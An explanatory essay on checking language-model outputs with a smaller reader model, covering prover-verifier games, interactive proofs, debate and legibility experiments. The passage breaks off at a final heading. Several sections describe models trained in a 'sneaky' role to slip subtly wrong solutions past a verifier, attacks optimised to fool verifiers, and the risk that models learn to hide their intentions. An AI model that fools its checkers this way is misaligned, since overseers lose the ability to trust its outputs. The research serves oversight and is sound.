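# Checking whether a language model's output was understood by giving it to a second model, and the problem of verifying the verifier

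## What is being proposed, and what understanding would mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The most capable models now work alone for hours on software, mathematics and research, and their answers can be correct and still impossible to follow. One proposed remedy is to give each answer from such a model, the *writer model*, to a second and usually smaller language model, the *reader model*, before any person receives it. The reader model has to show that it understood the answer, and if it fails, the answer goes back for rewriting.

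A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a 2026 forum post about unclear machine writing, relays a typical example. During a coding task, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reported, "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang." The model had apparently invented codenames while reasoning and then used them in its report. Anthropic warns in a guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that after long sessions the model can write dense shorthand and refer to "thinking the user never saw". In *Write for people* (2026), the engineer Vicki Boykis complains that she can no longer parse the titles and descriptions of code changes across the internet, now that programs generate so many of them.

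Suppose the sentence about the scan hang is true, and a file-scanning program stopped freezing after the writer model removed a faulty step it had privately named "slim scan". The message is then correct and very short, but useless to anyone who was not there that morning.

### How the check runs

The reader model receives the message and perhaps the user's original request. It does not receive the conversation, the log of commands or the writer model's reasoning, because the user has not read those either. Telling the reader model to ignore the log would be less reliable than withholding it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) documents models that play a character and use facts the character could not know. Role-play is a different task from reading a report, but the same failure would ruin the check. A reader model that had the log could work out what "slim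 scan" meant and pass a message that would baffle the user.

The reader model then has to answer what was broken, what the writer model changed, and whether the user needs to do anything now. From the message alone, it can answer that something called a scan had hung and no longer does, but it cannot explain what a slim scan is or what changed.

A program can grade these replies against an answer key, or a third model or a person can judge them. The source of the key matters more than the choice of grader. If the writer model supplies the key, a good grade shows only that the message conveyed what the writer model had to report, so a mistaken report passes when the key contains the same mistake. Testing anything more, such as whether the report is correct, requires a key based on *ground truth*, meaning an answer or outcome known independently of both models.

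If the message passes, the system sends it. Otherwise, the system returns it to the writer model with the question the reader model could not answer. The writer model might then produce, "The file scanner no longer freezes. I removed a step that made it wait forever; you don't need to do anything." A fresh copy of the reader model should read the new version, because the old copy has already read the first draft. After two or three failures, the system should send the message to a person with a warning attached.

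The check can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a faulty or unclear output that gets through, and a *false alarm* is a good output that the check stops. A reader model given no context about the user's project will raise false alarms over terms the user knows. Too much context will lead to misses, because the model will fill gaps that the user can't.

Withholding context may also address one cause of the bad writing. The articulacy post suggests that models write as if every reader had followed the whole session because the model that graded them in training had done so. One commenter proposes a judge that sees only a random fragment, so that each passage has to make sense on its own.

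### Correct, convincing and understood

A reader check concerns only the last of three properties that people easily confuse. An output is correct if what it states is true or what it does works, convincing if a reader accepts it, and understood if the reader can follow it well enough to use it or see where it fails.

A recent proof shows that being correct, being convincing and being understood are separate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, produced with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At release the proof was correct, but outsiders had little reason yet to believe it and no hope of following it. It was convincing by the next day, because dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools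 had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities then certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But a week after the release, Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians still found it almost unreadable and that Alpöge had released no paper explaining it in ordinary language.

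Text can convince a reader that has not followed it, as a school arithmetic problem in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. OpenAI deliberately rewarded a large model for wrong solutions that a small model would accept. One of these solutions works through the problem patiently, in full sentences, but gives five times nine as 36. Early in the training, the large model could readily convince the small one with incorrect solutions.

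Another wrong solution calculates Shawna's age as three times five. Anyone who follows the reasoning will notice that the five applies to the father and will reject the answer. That reader has understood the solution even though it is wrong and didn't convince them.

Passing a reader check therefore doesn't show that a text is true. A commenter on the articulacy post argues that when the truth is unwelcome, a model can state it clearly or state a welcome falsehood just as clearly, and a test of clarity rewards both. Clarity still helps people catch errors. When OpenAI trained a model on the sums solely to get right answers, human evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. *Legibility*, the ease with which a reader can follow a text well enough to check or use it, therefore matters even to someone who cares only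 about correctness. *Checkability* is a narrower and more formal property, meaning that a given *verifier* (a person, a model or a program) accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. The Riemann proof is highly checkable for a Lean checker but almost illegible to a mathematician.

A claim that an output was understood must also specify who understood it. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) presents a notation that deliberately gives up human readability, though models can still recover its meaning. In *Glitter*, Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) point to texts that language models find highly predictable but people find incomprehensible.

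### Six tests of understanding

Nobody can inspect understanding directly, in a person or a model, so every check relies on what the reader can do after reading. These checks range roughly from weak to strong.

1. Rating clarity. The reader says whether the text is clear. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) the researchers asked 12 people, "Does this explanation make sense?" Nine said yes to each of two explanations, and all but one of the other replies were yes after a second reading. None of this rules out that some of the nine had misread the text, since a fluent text feels clear to a reader who has the wrong idea of it.

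2. Restating. The reader puts the text into other words. Swapping in synonyms is enough to pass, and so is producing the expected phrase. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Guessing the Teacher’s Password* is about students who offer "heat conduction" as the explanation of a puzzle because it sounds like what the teacher wants, with no idea of what it would predict.

3. Answering questions. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) describes a version for computer code, in which models take the place of human subjects and answer comprehension questions with four choices each. The researchers pose every question several times, take the majority answer and compare it with a key from an earlier study of people. A model can get such questions right from general knowledge or by eliminating silly options, and blind guessing gets a quarter of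 them.

4. Finding an error. Someone plants a mistake and the reader has to locate it. Much depends on the mistake. "Five times nine is 36" gives itself away to anyone who knows the multiplication table, including a reader with no idea whose age is in question. Shawna's "three times five" is flawless arithmetic, and only someone who has followed the problem will object to it.

5. Continuing the work. The reader takes over where the text leaves off. Every's *Use Fable before you know what to ask* tells of a user who had the expensive model write down its method for cutting video clips, scripts included, so that a fresh session of a cheaper model could work from the instructions next time. Good scripts will carry a reader that understands none of them. The user planned to bring the expensive model back when the format changed, which is about where rote following would give out.

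6. Applying the idea to a new case. The tester changes the circumstances so that the text's own answer no longer fits. This is the hardest test to fake by copying, but a reader that knew the method beforehand will pass it whatever the text is like. The remedy is to set the same case to a copy of the reader that has not read the text, and to credit the text only with the difference.

The order is loose, since a probing question can demand more than an easy new case. Checks that take less work to prepare are likely to be weaker. A clarity rating needs no answer key, whereas someone has to invent a new case and know its correct answer.

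### The exam proposal and what came after it

The idea of grading an AI by whether its audience can pass a test predates current models. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, posted *True understanding comes from passing exams* on the forum LessWrong on 6 February 2017. Armstrong was concerned with true answers that are useless because they are incomprehensible or misleading. For example, an AI could truthfully say that a plan will reduce the incidence of cancer without mentioning that this is because everyone will be dead. An earlier post, *Humans as a truth channel*, had suggested making a person carry facts from one AI to another. But a person can carry a message without understanding it, so Armstrong proposed using an exam to test understanding.

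Two AIs start with the same probabilities, *P*, about some subject. The first AI receives further evidence, revises its probabilities to *P′*, and tries to convey *P′* to a person. One yes-or-no question is then drawn at random from an enormous set of *N* questions. The second AI, which still has only *P* and gets no information from the person, rewords the question so that the person can understand it. The person answers, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

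Each detail blocks a way of cheating. If *N* is large enough, the first AI cannot simply drill the person in the answers. The questions are all close to 50–50 under *P*, so the second AI has no answer to reveal when it rewords them. The set also contains the negation of every question, so someone who always replies "no" scores exactly half. The exam is a surprise, held with a small probability ε after any given conversation, so the first AI has to explain well every time but the person seldom has to take it.

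Armstrong claimed only that passing exams is a necessary part of understanding, and the comments show why it may not be enough. One reader suggested that the first AI could have the person memorise a compressed string as a row of imagined objects, a "memory palace". The second AI would then turn each technical question into one such as "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color". The reply conceded that this could work, though it is brittle, since both AIs must know the exact sequence. It left open whether memorised data would beat something like real understanding across a billion questions. Another commenter observed that most of the differences between *P* and *P′* might be trivial from a human point of view. A person could then do well on random questions and still not know about the one change that mattered.

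In Armstrong's design, a person takes the test and the second AI only clarifies the questions. A reader check before release has the second model take the test in the person's place, which saves the person's time but makes the check depend on how well the model stands in for the person. A reader check also needs more questions. A single yes-or-no question is a fair incentive over thousands of conversations, but when it decides whether one message is released, a reader who guesses passes half the time. If the reader must answer all of *k* independent yes-or-no questions correctly, the chance of passing by guessing falls to 1/2^*k*, or about one in a thousand for ten questions.

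Later work approached the same problem in several ways. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they also had a model's criticisms. By 2024 OpenAI was training a large model on a small model's verdicts, in the experiment that produced the example about Shawna's father. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which other models increasingly have to read.

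### Why the reader is usually small, and who is the teacher

One reason to use a small reader model is cost. The check runs on every output, sometimes several times, so a reader as expensive as the writer could double the bill.

The other reason is that a small model paired with a large one resembles people relying on systems much more capable than themselves. People may soon have to do this, but nobody can yet run that experiment. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) makes this argument for supervision, with a model at the level of GPT-2 supervising the far stronger GPT-4. For the school sums, OpenAI chose a verifier with roughly a thousandth of the large model's pretraining compute, the computation used in the first and largest stage of training.

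These two reasons can favour different models. Economy favours the cheapest reader that does the job, while the analogy requires one that gets confused where people do. A commenter on the articulacy post doubts that small models do. The commenter warns against improving Fable's prose by having it explain things to Haiku, a much smaller Anthropic model, because a weak model and a person who lacks context misunderstand in different ways. The engineer puzzled by "slim scan" may be an expert who wasn't there. Withholding the log puts a reader model of any size in the same position, and using a less capable model adds a handicap that the engineer may not have.

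The literature's terms "teacher" and "student" are confusing here because the larger model has a different role in two common kinds of training. In distillation, it is the teacher, and a small model learns to imitate it. In weak-to-strong training, it is the student and learns from labels that the small model supplies.

| Setting | Larger model | Smaller model | Which one learns |
|---|---|---|---|
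| Distillation | teacher | student | the smaller |
| Weak-to-strong training | student | teacher, or "supervisor" | the larger |
| Prover-verifier training | prover | verifier | both |
| Reader check before release | writer model | reader model | neither |

Some papers also call the two models senior and junior. In a plain reader check, the larger model explains, as a teacher would, and the smaller one takes a test, but the score is used to grade the explanation rather than the smaller model.

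### The question of the second checker

The reader model's verdict is also a language model's output, so it may be wrong for the same reasons as the text it judges. A third model could check the reader, as one commenter on Armstrong's post half-suggested in proposing "a third adversarial AI" to set the exam questions, but the third model would need checking too. If each verifier is trusted only because another approved it, where does the series end, and what would justify stopping there?

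## What a weaker checker can guarantee in theory

A checker can be less capable than the model it checks, because checking an answer can take much less ability than finding it. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Someone who tries each prime in turn will fail 23 times before reaching 89, which gives 89 × 97. A checker that can multiply but doesn't know how to factor needs only one multiplication to check a proposed pair. It accepts 89 and 97 and rejects every wrong pair, such as 87 and 99, whose product is 8,613, however well the writer model argues for it.

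Multiplying the factors lets the checker confirm the answer without showing how the writer model found them or making the checker any better at factoring. If the factors are hundreds of digits long, a laptop can multiply them in an instant but may have no practical way to factor the result.

### Completeness and soundness

The multiplying checker is reliable because it accepts every right answer and no wrong one. To state this formally, let *x* be a problem and *z* a proposed solution. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, the paper behind OpenAI's experiment with school sums, define two properties for a helpful writer *h* and a verifier *v*:

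- *Completeness*: for every *x*, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1. The helpful writer always produces a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: for every writer *s* in the same model family and every *x*, if *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0. No such writer can get a wrong solution past the verifier.

Completeness needs only one cooperative writer, whereas soundness has to hold against all of them, including any that are trying to deceive.

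Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness mixes correctness with checkability, because it requires the writer to be right about everything. They require only that the verifier accept whenever the writer is right. A writer that gets some problems wrong can then still be checkable, which describes real models better.

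### Proof by questioning

Some claims have no short certificate like a pair of factors, but a weak checker may still be able to test them by asking questions. For example, a colour-blind checker has two balls that feel identical, and the writer claims that one is red and the other green. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The writer can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess and will almost always get at least one of ten rounds wrong, as would a reader guessing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

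This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. The verifier must accept a true claim from an honest writer with probability at least 1 − ε_c, and reject a false claim from any writer with probability at least 1 − ε_s. The errors ε_c and ε_s must add up to less than 1. A verifier that ignored the claim and accepted every claim with probability *p* would have errors of 1 − *p* and *p*, which add up to exactly 1, so the condition rules out verdicts that don't depend on whether the claim is true.

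Allowing a small chance of error makes a large difference to what a verifier can check. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) explain in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that a verifier that must never accept a false claim is limited to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The factoring example is in NP. A verifier that can ask random questions and tolerate a tiny risk of error can handle all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

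### Learning a proof by playing a game

A person designed the ball-swapping test, but most tasks have no such test. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn one. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The writer, or "prover", earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and oppose each other when it is "no".

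One of their tasks used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares containing a small plus sign, either red or blue. The writer saw the whole grid and always argued for the same colour. The verifier could inspect only small patches, so it needed a location to inspect. After training, the writer sent the location of the plus if the plus was the colour it argued for, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier inspected that location and gave its own verdict. The researchers then froze the verifier and optimised messages to fool it. Its precision, the share of its "yes" verdicts that were right, was still 0.99, compared with zero for a verifier trained alongside a writer that always cooperated.

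The order in which the players commit to their strategies affects which outcomes are stable. A verifier that sees the problem before choosing a strategy can ignore the writer and choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right. A writer that has to commit first does best by sending uninformative messages, because informative ones would also help the verifier reject false claims. If both commit at once, a complete and sound protocol is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message. The stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound protocols only when the verifier commits first and the problem appears afterwards.

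### The equilibrium theorem

Kirchner and colleagues adapted this game to written solutions. One writer plays two roles, a helpful one that should give correct solutions and a sneaky one that should give incorrect ones. The verifier scores an even mixture of solutions from both roles and loses points when its score doesn't match whether the solution is correct. The writer gets a higher reward for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score.

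The verifier again goes first, like an exam board that has to publish its marking scheme before the exam. Honest candidates and cheats both read the scheme and write whatever will earn them the most marks. The board anticipates this and chooses the scheme that will work best given their responses. The result is a *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium* if no other scheme would work better for the board and no candidate can gain by writing something else.

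Theorem 1 of the paper connects this equilibrium to checkability. A verifier and a helpful writer have both completeness and soundness if and only if they form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium together with some sneaky writer.

If a verifier and helpful writer are complete and sound, they form an equilibrium with a sneaky writer that gives any wrong solution, because none of the three can do better by changing only its own strategy. The helpful writer already gets the highest possible score, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The sneaky writer scores zero, but any other wrong solution would also score zero, and a correct one would violate its role and score even lower.

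Completeness and soundness hold at any equilibrium in which the verifier makes no mistakes. The helpful writer must solve every problem correctly, because otherwise it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. The verifier must give those solutions full marks, because anything less would be a mistake. No wrong solution can score above zero, because the sneaky writer would gain by switching to it.

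The second half depends on the verifier making no mistakes at equilibrium, which Kirchner and colleagues assert without proving. Kim and Lee, in proving a variant of the theorem, explain that this holds because a perfect classifier is among the verifier's options. Anil and colleagues assume that a complete and sound verifier exists.

Without an assumption like this, the theorem is false. A verifier could be so limited that it must give every solution the same score. Half the solutions it sees are correct, so under the usual logarithmic penalty it does best by giving every solution a score of ½. The helpful writer keeps giving correct solutions and the sneaky writer keeps giving wrong ones. Neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium even though the verifier cannot tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

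### Where language models depart from the theorem

The theorem has three further assumptions, and language models satisfy them only in part.

The proof assumes that the writers are deterministic and can use any function from problems to solutions. Language models choose their words partly at random and can produce only some of those functions. The second difference is probably more serious, because the proof relies on the sneaky writer finding every weakness in the verifier, however obscure. A real model may miss one, and training can then converge with the weakness still there for a stronger model to find later. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier might accept wrong proofs that are merely hard to find.

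The theorem also requires a known correct answer to every problem, because both players' rewards depend on it. School arithmetic meets this requirement because it comes with an answer key, but new research and unusual software repairs, where a check is most useful, do not.

Finally, the players have to reach the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding one efficiently with neural networks, so they aim for an approximate, local equilibrium instead. They relax the two properties to match, requiring that the helpful writer is usually right, that the verifier usually accepts its correct solutions, and that the verifier seldom falls for a limited set of attacks. These weaker properties are reasonable to measure, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

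### More rounds, or a rival

Hammond and Adam-Day show that the equivalence in the 2021 game fails once the verifier may act at random and sometimes err. Their counterexample has four possible inputs, one of which comes up at least a third of the time. The verifier reduces its average loss by getting the common input right at the expense of the others, so the equilibrium is no longer a valid proof system. Their *neural interactive proofs* let the players exchange many messages and penalise the worst case instead of the average. Valid proof systems and approximate equilibria then coincide again, and the class of problems that can in theory be verified grows from NP to PSPACE. But minimising the worst case is hard in practice, because a training set contains only a sample of the possible cases. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating these methods as a guarantee of safety.

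Whether a legal contract is correct depends on human judgement, which has no mathematical definition. The main theorems about interactive proofs fail when a computation relies on such a black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this by adding a second, competing model. One model writes out its entire reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is, provided that small shifts in people's judgements cannot add up to a different conclusion. The honest model needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the method works only if people could check every step of the reasoning, given enough time.

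Debate also assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that needs only one model when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would still hold if a small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The verifier can then spot-check on the order of 1/ε judgements. No single-model method works for every task, because some conclusions depend on every judgement being right.

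### A right verdict without understanding

These results guarantee something about the verdict on a claim, which a verifier can get right without understanding anything. The colour-blind checker ends up nearly certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red. Cryptographers design *zero-knowledge proofs* so that the verifier learns only that a claim is true.

The equilibrium theorem also allows unreadable solutions. A perfect classifier could check only the final answer against the key, so a page of gibberish that ended in the right number would satisfy both completeness and soundness. If training against a small verifier does make solutions easier to read, the reason must be that verifier's limits, which the theorem does not include. Kirchner and colleagues say that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

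Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call their goal "verifiability without transparency". In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser checks one of the schedule's *J* requirements, chosen at random, against fixed records. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says. A passed check counts as evidence for the claim, but a question that only asks for clarification does not, even though the whole purpose of a reader check is to make things clear.

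Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but because their verifier is a person who can make mistakes, it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, independently, and rejects the schedule at the first failure, a good schedule has only about a 67% chance of passing 20 checks.

The theory also takes the verifier's reliability as given. The organiser's 1/*J* follows from a random choice and reliable records, but a language model has no comparable figure. Zhang and colleagues would accept a model as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit, whatever strategy the writer uses. Good average accuracy is not enough, because a writer could exploit a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) claims no formal guarantees when both parties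 are language models, since a verifier near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts were close to chance.

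## Experiments that train a model to be followed by a smaller one

The theory allows unreadable solutions, so only an experiment can show whether a small verifier pushes a large model towards readable text. Kirchner and colleagues ran one in 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family and problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions that typically take two to eight steps to solve.

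The researchers first rewarded a large model only for correct answers. A program compared the model's final number with the answer key, and training made solutions with the right number more likely. Accuracy rose, but the model began solving each problem in several ways within a single answer, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final numbers were still right. Accuracy dropped sharply only at around 8,000 training steps, when the solutions hit the maximum length.

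The team then changed the reward so that the large model also had to convince a small verifier, and kept retraining the verifier on the large model's attempts to fool it.

### One writer in two roles

Each round of this training begins with the verifier, which learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. The verifier then stays fixed while the writer model learns to get high scores from it. The two models train on separate halves of the problem set.

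The writer is randomly instructed to play a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, it is told to explain every step of its solution. The sneaky instructions add a "dishonest mode" in which it must include a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid, and must not point the flaw out.

The writer produces a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in the batch. Let *a* be 1 if the solution fits the role (correct from the helpful writer, incorrect from the sneaky one) and −1 if it doesn't. The reward *R* is then:

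*R* = *a* × *V*′ if *V*′ is above zero, and *R* = −1 otherwise.

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions from the helpful writer scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, which average 0.5. If the first is correct, it gets a reward of 2.5. If the second is wrong, it gets −0.5. The last two get −1 each, even if they are correct, because their scores are below average. A correct solution with a below-average score can therefore get a lower reward than a wrong one with a score slightly above average.

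This breaks a condition of the equilibrium theorem, which requires any solution that fits its role to earn more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that met the condition, but the verifier no longer became steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could score well by recognising which role had written a solution. A very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout that training. Under the reward in the formula, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

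After each round, the writer's new solutions join the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Both models then restart from their original weights, and only the collected solutions carry over.

Over successive rounds, the helpful writer solved more problems, and the sneaky writer needed more training steps to produce wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful writer's correct ones. A single model played both roles, so the sneaky writer may have struggled only because it shared weights with the helpful one. To test this, the team trained separate attackers only to fool the verifier, using three different rewards. These attackers also needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the writer's pretraining compute withstood all three attacks for as long as the team ran them. A verifier with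 a thousandth of the writer's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

The wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier also changed over the rounds. One from the initial round multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, then subtracts 110 and gets 33. One from round 3 concerns two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. They need three gallons, but the solution calculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and buys four. The remaining steps are correct given that error, so each flatmate pays 100 dollars instead of 75. When GPT-4 graded short portions of many such solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds, but the worst portion in each solution remained very poor.

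### How small the verifier should be

Training went much the same when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the writer's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak writer whose text was hard to follow. For example, when this writer was given a question about the age of Shawna's father, its output began with many sentences about defining "useful concepts" and ended by stating that he had paid 385 dollars.

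When the verifier was as large as the writer, the writer became good at solving the problems, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds of training.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a writer can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison is biased towards the middle of the range, because the team tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the verifier with a thousandth of the compute and reused that mix at the other sizes. They acknowledge that poor settings might explain the failures at the extremes.

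The result is evidence against using the most capable reader model available, at least in training. But it doesn't give developers a size ratio they can apply to a different pair of models or a harder task, because what a verifier can check depends on the problems as well as on its size.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues separately tested whether any of this helped people, using 75 contractors. Each contractor saw a problem with a proposed solution and had 45 seconds to decide whether the solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers told them to overlook awkward language and, if time ran out, to guess from what they had read so far.

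The solutions came from the original model, from two checkpoints in the training for correctness alone, and from the helpful writer at the end of each round. Every contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each source, in random order. The team left out problems for which a model had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, and discarded the work of four contractors who did no better than chance. The trial produced 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

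The contractors could reliably tell whether the original model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems that model could not solve reliably, where a human check would be most useful.

The contractors judged the helpful writer's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end they judged them as well as they had judged the original model's, although the helpful writer solved many more problems. The training therefore kept the model's solutions as legible as they had been at the start while its accuracy rose. They were already legible at the start because the original model had learned from mathematics written by people.

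The evidence about the sneaky writer is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky writer's solutions as training went on, which would mean that flaws hidden from a small model are also hidden from people. But that result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue would have lowered their accuracy even if the flaws had become no subtler, while practice would have raised it, and the pilot cannot separate the two effects. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, and their human data on the equal-sized verifier come from it too.

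Even the main trial measured only how well people could judge correctness in 45 seconds. Someone might spot a wrong sum in that time without being able to explain the method or use it again. The time limit also favours solutions that are quick to read, which may not be the ones that teach a patient reader most.

### The legibility tax

The helpful writer was easier to check than the model trained only for correctness, but it solved fewer problems, a loss of accuracy called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee report that the helpful writer solved 60% of the problems and the other model 80%, a difference of 20 percentage points. OpenAI says the helpful writer improved half as much as the model trained only for correctness. If both descriptions are right, the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

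A loss of accuracy that large would matter in practice. A developer could reasonably accept some loss if people caught more of the remaining mistakes, but many customers would notice the wrong answers before they noticed the clearer explanations.

The legibility tax may be smaller than it looks, because Kirchner and colleagues used the same text to work out the solution and to explain it to the verifier. A language model works out a problem by writing, so pressure to keep the text tidy could have interfered with the working. They suggest letting one model solve the problem without that pressure and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. They also worry that pressure on a model's working might teach it to hide its intentions, which is another reason to avoid it.

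It is also unclear how much of the remaining legibility came from the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they could have stopped the training for correctness early and kept a less accurate but more legible model, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. A version stopped at 60% would have been the most informative comparison for the helpful writer, because if people could check both equally well, the verifier would have added little.

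### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried the two-model arrangement in 2026. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and then kept it fixed. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the solution so that a smaller verifier can check it. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion.

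The translator also has two roles. The faithful role must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and the sneaky role must argue for a wrong one. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier trains on both kinds of text, again in rounds. The faithful translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing text when the solver is right, but is penalized for a convincing text when the solver is wrong.

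The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation. Before training, Llama-2-7b-chat got 9.6% right. Kim and Lee also trained a single model to solve and explain at once, as Kirchner and colleagues had done, and it got 22.3% right. On these figures, the translator avoids almost all of the legibility tax.

The 22.3% figure exaggerates the advantage, however. The single model had to write its proof without doing scratch work first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been another main cause of its poor accuracy. Their models, training methods and prompts also differed from those in the original experiment, and they stopped at round 4 because the sneaky role could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their single model improved about a quarter as much as the solver, while OpenAI reported that its own improved half as much.

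The translator's 56.9% is also less impressive than it sounds. Its final answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of test cases, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness. But its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so a model can achieve this kind of faithfulness by copying one number.

Kim and Lee ran no human trial, so we don't know whether the new text is easier for people to follow. They say the translations generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. They saw little improvement in legibility with a verifier of only 0.5 billion parameters.

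### An answer kept and a step lost

One of Kim and Lee's sample problems shows what a shorter translation can leave out. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The untrained translator is long-winded but includes both calculations. After eight rounds, the faithful translator lists 42 books lent yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without adding the two numbers.

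The sneaky translator's version from the same round also finds 42 and 126, but gives 126 as its answer. The two texts differ mainly in the last line. To tell them apart, a reader has to remember that the question asks for a total and then do the missing addition.

That is easy here, and the verifier could probably do it too. But if the verifier can supply a missing step, a shorter text that omits the step may score just as well. With harder problems, the missing step could be the one a person most needs to see. Roytburg and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning that looks coherent from line to line but skips something only a strong model can fill in. This is one reason they directly measure what weaker models can do with the reasoning.

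A translation can also keep the answer while replacing the reasoning. Suppose the solver reached 168 through two errors that cancelled out. The translator could write a correct derivation ending in 168, and the translation would count as faithful even though the solver never reasoned that way. A stricter test would plant an error in the solver's working and check whether the translation kept it.

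Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify a solution however the model found it, from explainability, which concerns how the model actually reasoned. Which one a reader needs depends on what they want to know. For someone who only needs the number of library books, a new and valid derivation is as good as the original. But a sensible reason invented afterwards would hide the real one from an engineer who wants to know why a model deleted a file.

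Translation has a practical advantage for a reader check before release because it leaves the solver unchanged. A developer could add a translator to an existing model and have it rewrite messages that fail the check. The check would also have to compare the translation with the original working, since a reader that sees only the translation cannot detect what the translator changed.

### Taking turns at the same solution

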